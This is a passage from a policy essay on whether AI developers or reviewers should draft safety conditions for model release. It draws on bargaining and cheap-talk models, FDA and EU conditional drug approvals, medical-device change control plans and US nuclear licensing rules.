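However, amending a draft usually takes staff time, and it can start an argument that delays the release. Suppose the reviewer has a veto and would give up as much as 1.5 points to avoid amending. The developer can then write 6.5, because changing it to 8 would gain the reviewer only 1.5 points. If the reviewer would give up 4 points or more, the developer can write 4 again. The first draft is therefore worth as many points to the developer as the reviewer would give up to avoid amending it, up to a limit of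 4.

This gives a small reviewer a reason to write the first draft even if it is allowed to amend one. Changing a percentage is easy, but requiring a different kind of safeguard is much harder if the developer has built its whole safety case around the original one.

### Advice from a developer that knows more

The example assumes that both sides know what each safeguard achieves, but a developer usually knows more about its own system. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an adviser who knows the facts but doesn't quite share the decision-maker's goal.

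Suppose that, on a new scale, the right level of a safeguard is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The reviewer wants the right level but knows only this range. The developer knows the right level but wants one that is lower by a fixed amount b, its bias. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the developer may choose a level slightly below 0.) The reviewer's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

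If the developer decides, it always chooses a level that is too low by b, and the reviewer loses b². If the reviewer decides without information, its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12. The reviewer therefore does better by letting the developer decide when b is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.29.

The developer could also just give advice, but the reviewer can't trust an exact figure. If it did, a developer with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.5 when the right level was 0.6. The reviewer would learn to add 0.1, and the developer would then report an even lower figure. Crawford and Sobel show that the adviser ends up revealing only which of several ranges contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) found errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

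With a bias of 0.1, the developer can report one of two ranges, divided at 0.7. The reviewer sets the level at 0.35 if the developer reports the lower range and at 0.85 if it reports the upper one. When the right level is exactly 0.7, the developer wants 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so it gains nothing by lying. The lower range is much wider because the developer benefits from claiming that little protection is needed, so the reviewer can infer less from that claim.

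With N ranges, the reviewer's average loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where b is the bias and N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For a bias of 0.1, N is 2 and the loss is about 0.031. For a bias of 0.4, N is 1, so the reviewer learns nothing from the advice.

| Arrangement | Reviewer's average loss, b = 0.1 | Reviewer's average loss, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | 0.010 | 0.160 |
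| Developer advises, reviewer decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Reviewer decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Reviewer sets a minimum, developer decides above it | 0.009 | 0.075 |

In the last row, the reviewer sets the best minimum, which in this set-up equals the bias. With a large bias, the developer usually chooses the minimum and exceeds it only when the right level is above 0.8. This arrangement has the lowest loss in both columns, but the reviewer has to know roughly how biased the developer is.

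Dessein (2002) shows in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a decision-maker does better by handing the decision to an expert than by asking for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme, because an expert who fears a veto adjusts the proposal to avoid one, and the proposal then reveals less of what the expert knows.

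Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disagrees about the veto. In his model, a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict if it stops the expert from submitting low-quality proposals. His version seems closer to AI approvals, where some systems may be too dangerous to release on any terms. A reviewer without a veto would have to rely on the developer to hold those systems back.

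These models are about who decides, and a draft is only a proposed decision. If the reviewer signs whatever the developer writes, the developer has in effect decided, and the first row of the table applies. If the reviewer can amend the text freely, the draft is a form of advice. The case for letting the developer decide therefore doesn't directly support letting it draft. However, a reviewer who knows little can still lose a lot by rewriting a draft from a developer with a small bias.

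### Why a reviewer might limit its own amendments

An expert that expects others to rewrite its text has less reason to study the subject. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, used this to explain why the US House of Representatives often chooses to give up its power to amend bills that its committees have studied and drafted. Under such a closed rule, the House must choose between the committee's bill and the existing law. Under an open rule, it can change the bill as it likes.

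In the safeguard example, the bias is still 0.1, but a standard condition of 0.5 now applies if the reviewer refuses the developer's proposal. If the right level is below 0.2 or above 0.6, the developer proposes 0.1 less than the right level, and the reviewer accepts because the standard condition would be further off. If the right level is between 0.4 and 0.6, the standard condition stands. If it is between 0.2 and 0.4, the developer proposes 0.1, which on average is as bad for the reviewer as 0.5. The reviewer's average loss is about 0.015, half its average loss when it can amend freely.

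The difference is larger if the developer has to pay to learn the right level. In the same units as the losses, learning it is worth about 0.088 to the developer under a closed rule and about 0.053 under an open one. If the necessary tests cost 0.07, the developer will run them only under the closed rule. The reviewer then loses 0.015 under the closed rule and 0.083 under the open rule, where it has to decide without the test results.

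Limiting amendments helps the reviewer only when the two sides want similar things. If the developer would run the tests anyway, the open rule is better for the reviewer once the bias exceeds about 0.16. The reviewer also has to keep its promise to limit amendments. Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the House commits to a rule before it sees the bill, though they acknowledge that in practice it votes on the rule afterwards. A safety regulator would find such a promise very hard to keep, because the public would expect it to correct an obvious mistake.

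The argument is also weaker where a developer can't release a model without evidence. The threat of refusal already gives the developer a reason to run tests, so the reviewer doesn't need to give up amendments to get them. Where that threat is missing, the reviewer can make testing less burdensome. The House did something similar for energy legislation in the 1970s, after several sessions had failed to pass any. It set up a special committee with its own staff and comparatively moderate members, and allowed only that committee to offer amendments. The legislation passed, but because the House made all three changes at once, nobody can tell how much the limit on amendments contributed.

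Article 93 of the EU's AI Act resembles a closed rule in one respect. If the Commission rejects a developer's commitments, it is left with roughly what it would write itself, knowing less than the developer does. But the Commission can also press for better commitments during the talks, which makes the procedure more like an open rule.

### Evidence from a laboratory and from Congress

In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018), Battaglini, Lai and colleagues tested a later version of Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory in a laboratory. Two participants played committee members who informed a legislature. Under the open rule the legislature could make any decision, and under the closed rule it had to choose between one member's proposal and the status quo. The members were biased but still gave information that improved the legislature's decisions, though they conveyed less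 when their biases were more extreme.

The results were less favourable to limiting amendments. When the biases were moderate, the open rule produced a result less tilted towards the drafter, and this advantage outweighed any extra information gained under the closed rule. This counts against closed rules in the same cases where the 1987 theory recommends them, although a second expert also lets the legislature check the first.

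Votes in the House fit the theory somewhat better. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) finds that bills from more biased sponsors were less likely to get a closed rule, which protects a bill from amendment. A House worried about slanted drafts would do this, but party leaders could have had other reasons for protecting some bills.

### Anchoring

Real readers may not judge a draft as dispassionately as the readers in all these models do, because people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of volunteers and then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 when it had stopped at 65. A difference of 55 points on the wheel thus moved the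 median answer by 20 points, or about 36 per cent as much.

Other laboratories have reproduced anchoring in factual estimates like this one. Attempts to reproduce it in the prices people are willing to pay have had mixed results, and some found little effect. In bargaining experiments, higher opening offers tend to go with higher final prices.

If the same 36 per cent applied, a developer that proposed a blocking rate of 90 per cent instead of 98 would lower the reviewer's own figure by about 3 points. This is only an illustration. The volunteers knew little about the question and had nothing at stake, whereas a reviewer may have test results. On the other hand, the number on the wheel was meaningless, while a developer's figure comes with reasons, and a reviewer could sensibly give it some weight. A reviewer can protect itself with little effort by writing down its own figures before it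 opens the draft.

A draft may influence its reader more through what it leaves out than through what it includes. A reviewer can easily question a figure of 90 per cent but may never think of a test that the draft doesn't mention. The reviewer of a company's first safety case also has no earlier version to compare it with, whereas METR had one for Anthropic's risk report.

### Where real approvals differ from the models

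Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, but AI developers come back with a new model every few months. In the worked example, a reviewer with a veto is equally well off accepting or refusing a draft of 4. Because refusing may bring a stricter draft next time, a sensible developer would offer more than 4. Repetition can also help the drafter. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) considers how officials can exploit a sequence of elections. A developer could similarly start with a draft of 2 and return with 3 if the reviewer refuses, losing only time.

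If two reviewers must agree, and one accepts 4 while the other insists on 5, the developer has to write 5. If the developer can choose between them, it will write 4. When Lutnick told OpenAI to get the consent of more agencies before launching GPT-5.6, he may have made the terms stricter in this way, even if no agency drafted any of them.

A reviewer can also act as an intermediary between the developer and the body that decides. *Legislative committees as information intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) models a legislature that appoints a committee to question a lobbyist and draft a bill. In the model, the legislature can do best by appointing a biased committee. By analogy, a private verifier with some sympathy for developers might learn more from them than a hostile one would. That wouldn't justify letting developers choose their verifiers, since the legislature, not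 the lobbyist, appoints the committee in the model.

Claims about a safeguard are also easier to check than the advice in Crawford and Sobel's model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts that model with one in which people can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A reviewer can then treat silence as a bad sign, which gives a developer with good results a reason to show them. Access to test records brings the review closer to this second model and makes the developer's advice more useful than the table suggests.

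Finally, these models assume that the developer knows the truth, but in the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the jailbreak had unlocked. If the developer's own estimate of the right level is typically off by 0.2, letting it decide raises the reviewer's average loss by 0.04 and helps the reviewer only when the developer's bias is below about 0.21, instead of 0.29. If the reviewer's tests narrow the right level to a range 0.35 wide, the reviewer loses about 0.01 by deciding alone, the same as it would lose by letting a perfectly informed developer with a bias of 0.1 decide. Nobody has measured the bias of a frontier AI company, and the developer and the reviewer would probably estimate it very differently.

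## What does conditional approval of medicines and medical devices show?

Medicines regulators have granted conditional approvals for decades, and their record is a rough test of the bargaining models. The company usually writes much of the text, and the regulator can refuse it, but that veto is much weaker once the product is on sale.

| Regime | What the company owes | Who drafts | Who decides |
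|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | A trial that confirms the drug helps patients | Company and FDA settle the trial and its timetable | FDA |
| US postmarketing requirement | A study the law lets the FDA demand | FDA sets the task; company writes the study plan | FDA |
| US postmarketing commitment | A study the company agrees to run | Company and FDA | FDA accepts the promise |
| US risk evaluation and mitigation strategy | Precautions against a known danger of the drug | Company, once the FDA has decided that a strategy is needed | FDA |
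| EU conditional marketing authorisation | Further studies by set dates | Company proposes; the regulator's committee revises | European Commission |
| US predetermined change control plan | Tests of each planned change to a device | Manufacturer | FDA |

In every row, the company also produces most of the evidence that it has complied. The regulator can inspect records and reject a poor study, but it rarely runs a trial of its own.

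### Accelerated approval

It can take years of trials to learn whether a drug for a serious illness lengthens or improves lives. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve the drug sooner based on an early indicator, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while it sells the drug. If the trial does not confirm the benefit, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

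The company and the FDA agree on the timetable. The company knows how quickly it can recruit patients, and the FDA knows what result would persuade it. But a company waiting for approval has a reason to promise an early date, and less reason to meet it once the approval is granted. A missed date may therefore be due as much to an overly optimistic timetable as to slow work.

Congress's main source on these delays is the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. Its 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers all 278 applications that received accelerated approval from the FDA's drug centre between 1992 and the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between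 five and nearly 12 years late.

The resulting figure of 34 per cent covers only trials that were unfinished at the time, so it isn't the chance that a trial will be late. It leaves out finished trials, whether late or on time, and includes trials for recent approvals whose deadlines had not yet arrived, some of which will have been missed since.

Delay can be profitable. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public health insurance programmes, spent more than 18 billion dollars between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs behind the 35 late applications. That money was not necessarily wasted, because some of the drugs may turn out to work. But a company earning revenue on that scale loses little by finishing a trial slowly, and it could lose the whole product if the trial fails.

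About 13 per cent of the 278 approvals had ended in withdrawal, roughly as many in the little more than a year since January 2021 as in the previous three decades. Growth in the number of accelerated approvals explains part of the increase. The law had not changed, so more active enforcement of existing conditions probably explains some of the rest.

Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome studied the timing of confirmatory trials for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021. They concluded that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", according to the medical news site HCPLive.

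### The 2022 reform

A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug, and requires companies to report progress every six months, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The law also gives the FDA a larger role in drafting the conditions. By the day of approval, the agency must specify the conditions of the trial, which can include the study plan, enrolment targets and a completion date.

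FDA guidance had already recommended starting confirmatory trials early, but the agency had limited power to require it because guidance is not law. The FDA's data on cancer drugs suggested that an early start helps. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that accelerated approvals became full approvals nearly two years sooner if the confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval.

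Part of that gain is arithmetic, because a trial that starts a year earlier should finish about a year earlier. Well-funded companies may also be better at both starting and finishing trials. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, worried about companies with little money that wanted "to get their foot in the door" with a small study. The new power addresses this, since a company that can't afford to start the trial can't get the approval. It makes part of a post-approval duty a condition of release, and the FDA keeps its veto.

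It is harder to tell whether the reform has shortened delays, because many of the trials it affects will take years to finish. The FDA also has to use its powers well. HHS OIG later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, which the FDA had granted despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both. For one drug, the official file seemed to lack records of some meetings with the company, so outsiders can't tell what the FDA and the company discussed.

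### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously had a premature birth. In the trial supporting approval, fewer of the treated women gave birth before 37 weeks. The FDA considered this reasonably likely to mean healthier babies, and also weighed the lack of any other approved treatment. FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* says the approval was conditional on another trial to "verify and describe" the benefit to newborns.

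The company began enrolling women in that trial in 2009, before the approval, but did not finish until 2018. Recruitment was difficult in the United States, where women could already get the drug and had little reason to risk being given a placebo, so most participants came from other countries. The power Congress created in 2022 would not have helped much, because the trial was already under way. A requirement to enrol most of the participants before approval might have helped, but it would have delayed a drug that then looked promising.

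The trial, nearly four times as large as the original, found no improvement in the babies' health and no reduction in premature births. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the manufacturer, by then Covis, asked for a hearing, which was held in October 2022. In March 2023, according to Contemporary Pediatrics, Covis announced that it was withdrawing the drug voluntarily. The FDA still issued a formal decision, and the approvals of Makena and eight generic versions ended on 6 April (FDA, 2023).

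The FDA withdrew Makena two and a half years after the original proposal, as Craven (2023) notes in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. It was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market, according to Fortune (2023). In earlier cases, companies had given up once the FDA made clear it intended to act.

Much of the delay arose because the FDA had already approved Makena, so the company could keep selling it during a disagreement until the agency completed the withdrawal procedure.

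The argument over Makena might have been shorter if the conditions had specified which result, in which patients, would end the approval. The two trials had enrolled different groups of women, which raised the question of whether the drug still worked for some patients, such as those at high risk. Further analyses by the FDA found that these differences did not explain the conflicting results and that no subgroup benefited. With a more complete condition, the company would have had less to dispute in 2020, though it might still have demanded a narrower hearing.

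### Studies the FDA requires and studies it accepts as promises

The FDA distinguishes postmarketing requirements from postmarketing commitments. A requirement is a study the agency can legally impose, such as a confirmatory trial or, since a 2007 law, a study of a serious safety risk. A commitment is a study the company agrees in writing to run, though no law requires it to. Comparing the two looks like a convenient way to test whether binding conditions work better than voluntary ones.

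A simple comparison of completion rates can't answer that question, because the FDA does not assign studies to the two groups at random. It tends to use its legal powers where the stakes are high, and those studies may be harder to complete. The following invented figures assume that legal force raises the completion rate by 10 percentage points for every kind of study:

| | Large clinical trials | Small laboratory studies | All studies |
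|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 40 of 80 completed (50 per cent) | 18 of 20 completed (90 per cent) | 58 of 100 |
| Commitments | 8 of 20 completed (40 per cent) | 64 of 80 completed (80 per cent) | 72 of 100 |

The voluntary studies have the better overall record, even though legal force helps with both kinds of study. Real figures could understate or overstate the effect of legal force. For example, if the FDA used its powers only for simple studies, requirements would look more effective than they are.

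Another problem is that companies that negotiate generous deadlines will finish on time more often than those that accept tight ones, even if they work at the same speed. To account for this, researchers would need to match studies by type, size and original schedule, or compare similar studies from before and after the 2007 law. The before-and-after comparison would still be imperfect, because the law also changed other parts of drug regulation.

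The accelerated approvals show that a legal requirement doesn't guarantee that a trial will be on time, since every late trial in the inspector general's count was mandatory. Neither these approvals nor the unfinished studies for drugs approved in 2008 can show how much later the work would have been if it had been voluntary.

### Conditional authorisation in the European Union

In the European Union, a conditional marketing authorisation lasts for one year, and the company has to apply for each renewal. In its original application, the company proposes which studies it will complete and when. EU law calls these commitments specific obligations. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the proposal and can change it, and the European Commission takes the final decision. The authorisation lists the obligations and their dates, so the public can read them.

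At each renewal, the committee reviews the company's progress and may revise the obligations, which gives the regulator a regular opportunity to correct a poor first draft. Because the committee can also move deadlines, a company that finishes two years after the original date may be on time by the latest one. The American inspector general measured delay from the original dates, so a comparison of the two systems would have to do the same in Europe.

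An annual expiry date only partly reverses the fallback. Approval does not lapse automatically when a company fails to persuade the regulator, because the authorisation remains valid while the Commission considers the renewal application. Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, received a conditional authorisation in 2014, and the Commission renewed it repeatedly although the drug's benefit remained uncertain. In September 2023 the EMA's committee recommended against another renewal. The company asked for a re-examination, the Commission sent the case back to the committee, and the authorisation ended only in March 2025.

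The procedure took about 18 months, a year less than Makena's. One drug from each system is far too little evidence to conclude that the expiry date made the difference. But Translarna shows that a regulator can go through many yearly reviews without resolving the original doubt.

### Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies

Some drugs are useful but dangerous unless doctors, pharmacists and patients take precautions. If the FDA decides that ordinary labelling isn't enough, it can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). The company drafts the strategy and the FDA approves it. The strictest ones contain "elements to assure safe use", such as special training for doctors or a blood test before treatment. The company regularly sends the FDA assessments of whether the strategy is meeting its goals.

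The inspector general examined this system in HHS OIG's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013). There were 99 strategies in place at the end of 2011, and the review covered 49 of them. Pharmaceutical Commerce, a trade magazine, gives the breakdown:

| Result | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Met all their goals | 7 |
| Did not meet their goals | 21 |
| Result uncertain, or not yet evaluated | 21 |

The 19 strictest strategies, those with elements to assure safe use, did no better. Only one met all its goals, according to testimony by NCHR, a health research centre in Washington.

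Nobody knew whether half of the 42 strategies outside the seven successes had worked, though people often quote the seven as if all the others had failed. Applied Clinical Trials reported that nearly half of the companies' assessments lacked some of the information the FDA had asked for, and that companies sent 10 of the 49 late. The FDA could request specific data on whether a strategy worked but could not require them. It had also not found a reliable way to measure effectiveness.

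Both sides share responsibility for this weakness in the drafting, since the companies wrote strategies whose success was hard to measure and the FDA approved them. An FDA draft would not necessarily have been better, because the agency didn't know how to measure success either. But before approval, it could at least have refused any strategy that didn't require the company to deliver the data. That would have taken little effort and made up for the FDA's lack of legal power to demand the data later.

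The precautions also depend on people who had no part in writing them. A pharmacist who testified for NCHR said she might have to verify more than 300 medication orders in an eight-hour shift, or about one every minute and a half. She warned that pharmacists under such pressure may not always follow the requirements. A company can draft a demanding procedure with little burden to itself if somebody else has to carry it out. Many AI conditions would also depend on other people to carry them out, such as a rule that business customers must check the identity of their own users.

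A company that drafts the limits on who may use its product can gain a commercial advantage. Some strategies restrict a drug to certified pharmacies. Brand-name drug makers cited such restrictions when they refused to sell samples to generic manufacturers, which needed them to show that their copies were equivalent. Congress responded in 2019 with a law that lets generic manufacturers sue for samples. An AI developer that writes its own list of permitted users could similarly exclude competitors or critical researchers and call it a safety measure, so a reviewer should also check whom the list excludes.

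Since the inspector general's count, the FDA has ended some strategies altogether. In 2025 it removed the one for clozapine, an antipsychotic drug that can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells. The strategy had required doctors to report patients' blood counts to a central programme. The FDA still recommends the blood tests but concluded that the programme was no longer necessary. A condition with no review date can easily stay in force after it stops being useful.

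### Change control plans for AI-enabled devices

Carpenter and Ezell objected to drug-style approval on the grounds that AI models change after the regulator has examined them. The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for disease in scans. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application. The December 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval also created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the FDA approves them in advance.

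The manufacturer writes the plan and submits it with the application for the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it should have three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer may make and how the device should perform after each;
- a modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks set in advance;
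- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

The FDA updated this guidance in August 2025 and kept the three parts. Manufacturers can ask for comments on a draft plan before they apply, so the FDA may influence the text without writing it. It can also add its own terms under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, which says it may require labelling, performance standards for the changed device, and a notification if the device does not work as intended after a change.

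The same section of the law requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the changes in the manufacturer's plan, so a manufacturer can't win approval for a poor device by promising to improve it. Accelerated approval is more permissive, since it lets a company sell a drug before confirming the benefit. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the law, a competitor may compare its device only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one changed later under the plan.

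If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release an update without asking the FDA again. A significant change outside the plan probably requires a new application. Departing from the approved plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. The manufacturer does not have to make the planned changes.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the software in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. IMVARIA staff were among the paper's authors.

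The plan required the new version to pass the same tests as the original. It had to detect significantly more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clear significantly more than 80 per cent of those without it. The company also had to show that neither figure had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points. It ran both versions on the scans of the same 300 patients:

| | First version | Second version |
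|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software detected | 34 of 83 (41.0 per cent) | 37 of 83 (44.6 per cent) |
| Patients without the disease whom the software cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6 per cent) | 191 of 217 (88.0 per cent) |

The second version did better on both measures, by three patients on each. Chance could easily explain such a small gain, and the authors do not claim a statistically significant improvement. But the company only had to show that the software hadn't become much worse. Allowing for chance, the data were compatible with a fall of at most 1.2 percentage points in detection and 0.5 in clearance, well within the limit of 10.

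Comparing each update with the originally authorised version prevents small losses from adding up. If a manufacturer only had to compare each version with the previous one, five updates could each lose 2 points and still pass, leaving the device 10 points worse.

The company tested both versions on the same patients. This makes the comparison fair, but a developer that tests version after version on one set of patients gradually learns what works on that set. A stricter reviewer would probably have addressed this weakness. The model developers did not see the patients' diagnoses during the original study, which reduces the risk. A reviewer could reduce it further by holding a fresh set of scans and running the test itself, as the testing institute does in the invented filter condition.

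### How many manufacturers use the plans

Few manufacturers have written a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, looked at 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers to adoption have yet to be identified.

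The low number is surprising because a plan can save a lot of time. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual review took a median of 151 days in 2024. A manufacturer that expects several updates could avoid that wait each time. Perhaps many devices seldom change, or manufacturers can't predict their changes precisely enough to include them in a plan. The second explanation would count against using such plans for frontier AI, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

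The published counts conflict. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, counts 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, of which the FDA cleared 22 in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 that Almarie and colleagues found in 2024 alone. The researchers may have defined AI devices or plans differently. The public records are also unreliable. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's summary disagreed.

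Still, use of the plans seems to be growing, at least in radiology, where nearly two-thirds of those in the preprint date from 2025. Their quality is hard to judge from outside. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the plans reported all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a test protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The preprint gave the public documents an average score of 5 out of 8. None described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or a set level of decline that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain such terms, since manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of the public summaries, but doctors who use the devices can't tell.

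### Which AI changes a plan could cover

A change control plan works best for a product with a defined use and a known measure of success. Fibresolve is used for one question, and doctors can eventually find out whether its answer was right. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses and no comparable measure of success. Even within medicine, a plan does not permit "autonomous learning, new intended uses, or unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

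The method would suit some parts of a frontier system much better than others. It would suit the filter that blocks dangerous requests, which the developer needs to retrain often because attackers keep finding new ways around it. If a reviewer had to approve every update, users would be exposed during each review. The developer could instead write a plan that lets it retrain the filter on newly discovered attacks, provided that each version passes the reviewer's hidden tests and blocks at least as large a share of dangerous requests as the originally approved version. If an update failed, the previous filter would stay in place. A new underlying model would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

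## What do nuclear power and aviation show?

Drug regulators lose much of their leverage once a product is on sale. Nuclear regulators keep more of theirs, because an operator that breaches certain limits must stop the reactor and may need permission to restart it. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The three regimes below also divide the drafting in different ways:

| Regime | Who writes the general rule | Who writes the detailed limit or test | Who decides |
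|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor licences | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Operator, usually from a standard text | NRC |
| UK nuclear site licences | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Operator | ONR, where it chooses to approve the detail; otherwise the operator |
| US special conditions for aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | FAA writes the required result; manufacturer usually proposes the tests | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's own staff |

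### Technical specifications for American reactors

Under section 50.36 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), a company that wants to run an American reactor must propose technical specifications, which are the plant's operating limits and the tests that keep it within them. The commission can add others, and the approved text becomes part of the licence.

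A safety limit restricts a variable such as pressure to protect the barriers that hold back radioactivity. If the plant exceeds the limit, the operator must shut the reactor down and can't restart it until the NRC agrees. A limiting condition for operation sets the lowest acceptable performance of a piece of equipment. If the plant falls below it, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow. In the standard text for Westinghouse reactors, for example, an operator that loses one of its two emergency cooling systems has 72 hours to repair it. If the operator misses that deadline, it must take the reactor out of power operation within another six hours. The condition sets both the deadline and the consequence, so nobody has to negotiate them after the equipment breaks.

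The operator writes the first draft but has limited freedom over its content. The specifications must follow from the plant's safety analysis, and the operator must include a limiting condition for every item that meets any of four criteria. One criterion covers any variable whose starting value the operator assumed when it analysed a serious accident. For example, if the analysis assumes that a tank holds a certain amount of cooling water, that amount must become a condition. The operator therefore can't rely on a safeguard in its safety argument and leave it out of its licence. This protects well against a draft that misleads by omission, provided the safety analysis is complete.

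Someone has to select which details of a safety analysis report become licence conditions. Under section 50.36, if a licence from before 1969 has no designated specifications, the entire report is treated as its specifications, so every detail in it becomes a condition.

### How industry and the NRC wrote a standard text

Early specifications differed from plant to plant. NRC staff wrote standard versions in the 1970s, but these grew so long that minor requirements distracted operators from important ones. In 1987 the NRC published criteria for deciding what belonged in the specifications. Owners' groups, associations of companies with reactors from the same manufacturer, then drafted shorter versions. The NRC reviewed them and published a standard text for each main reactor type in 1992. It wrote the four criteria into section 50.36 in 1995, 27 years after the original rule.

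The Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry body, now proposes most changes to the standard text. Once the NRC approves a change, plants can apply to adopt it with much less argument. Under rules that apply from 3 December 2026, these applications also qualify for the fastest of three hearing tracks, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

For a new reactor design, the applicant proposes a generic text and puts square brackets around the details that each plant will fill in later. In its guidance, the NRC tells the applicant to explain how it developed the text and compared the design with the criteria. This shows the reviewer what the applicant included and why it left anything out.

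The owners' groups had an obvious interest in shorter specifications, and they got them. But before the NRC accepted their drafts, it had published a test for what they could remove, so it could judge each deletion without rewriting the whole text.

### Changes the operator can make without asking

Section 50.59 lets an operator change its plant without prior approval if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications and passes eight tests. As eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets them out, the operator needs permission if the change would:

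- raise the frequency of an accident already analysed, the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment, or the consequences of either, by more than a minimal amount (four tests);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two tests);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release;
- depart from the method of analysis on which the plant's safety case relies.

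The operator applies the tests itself. It must keep a written evaluation of each change and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

Change control plans for medical devices require the manufacturer to predict its changes. Section 50.59 instead sorts changes by their effects, so it also works for changes that nobody foresaw. That would be useful for AI, but the method depends on a thorough analysis of the original plant, against which the operator compares each change.

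The operator also has an incentive to conclude that it doesn't need the regulator's approval. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011 after deciding that section 50.59 allowed the new design without full prior review. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspectors found unexpected wear in both reactors, and the company closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed chances to question the company's evaluation. A full review might have missed the flaw too, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the conditions that caused the wear.

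The NRC wrote the present tests for *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), after operators had applied the previous ones inconsistently. Much of the advice on how to apply them comes from a handbook that the nuclear industry wrote and the NRC endorsed in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2000).

In July 2026 the NRC proposed giving operators more freedom, as part of a 553-page package (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an operator could use calculated risks, such as the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase in risk is minimal. It could also adopt a new method of analysis without asking the NRC, if it tested the method under a programme the NRC had approved. The NRC would then judge how operators test their computer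 models instead of judging each model.

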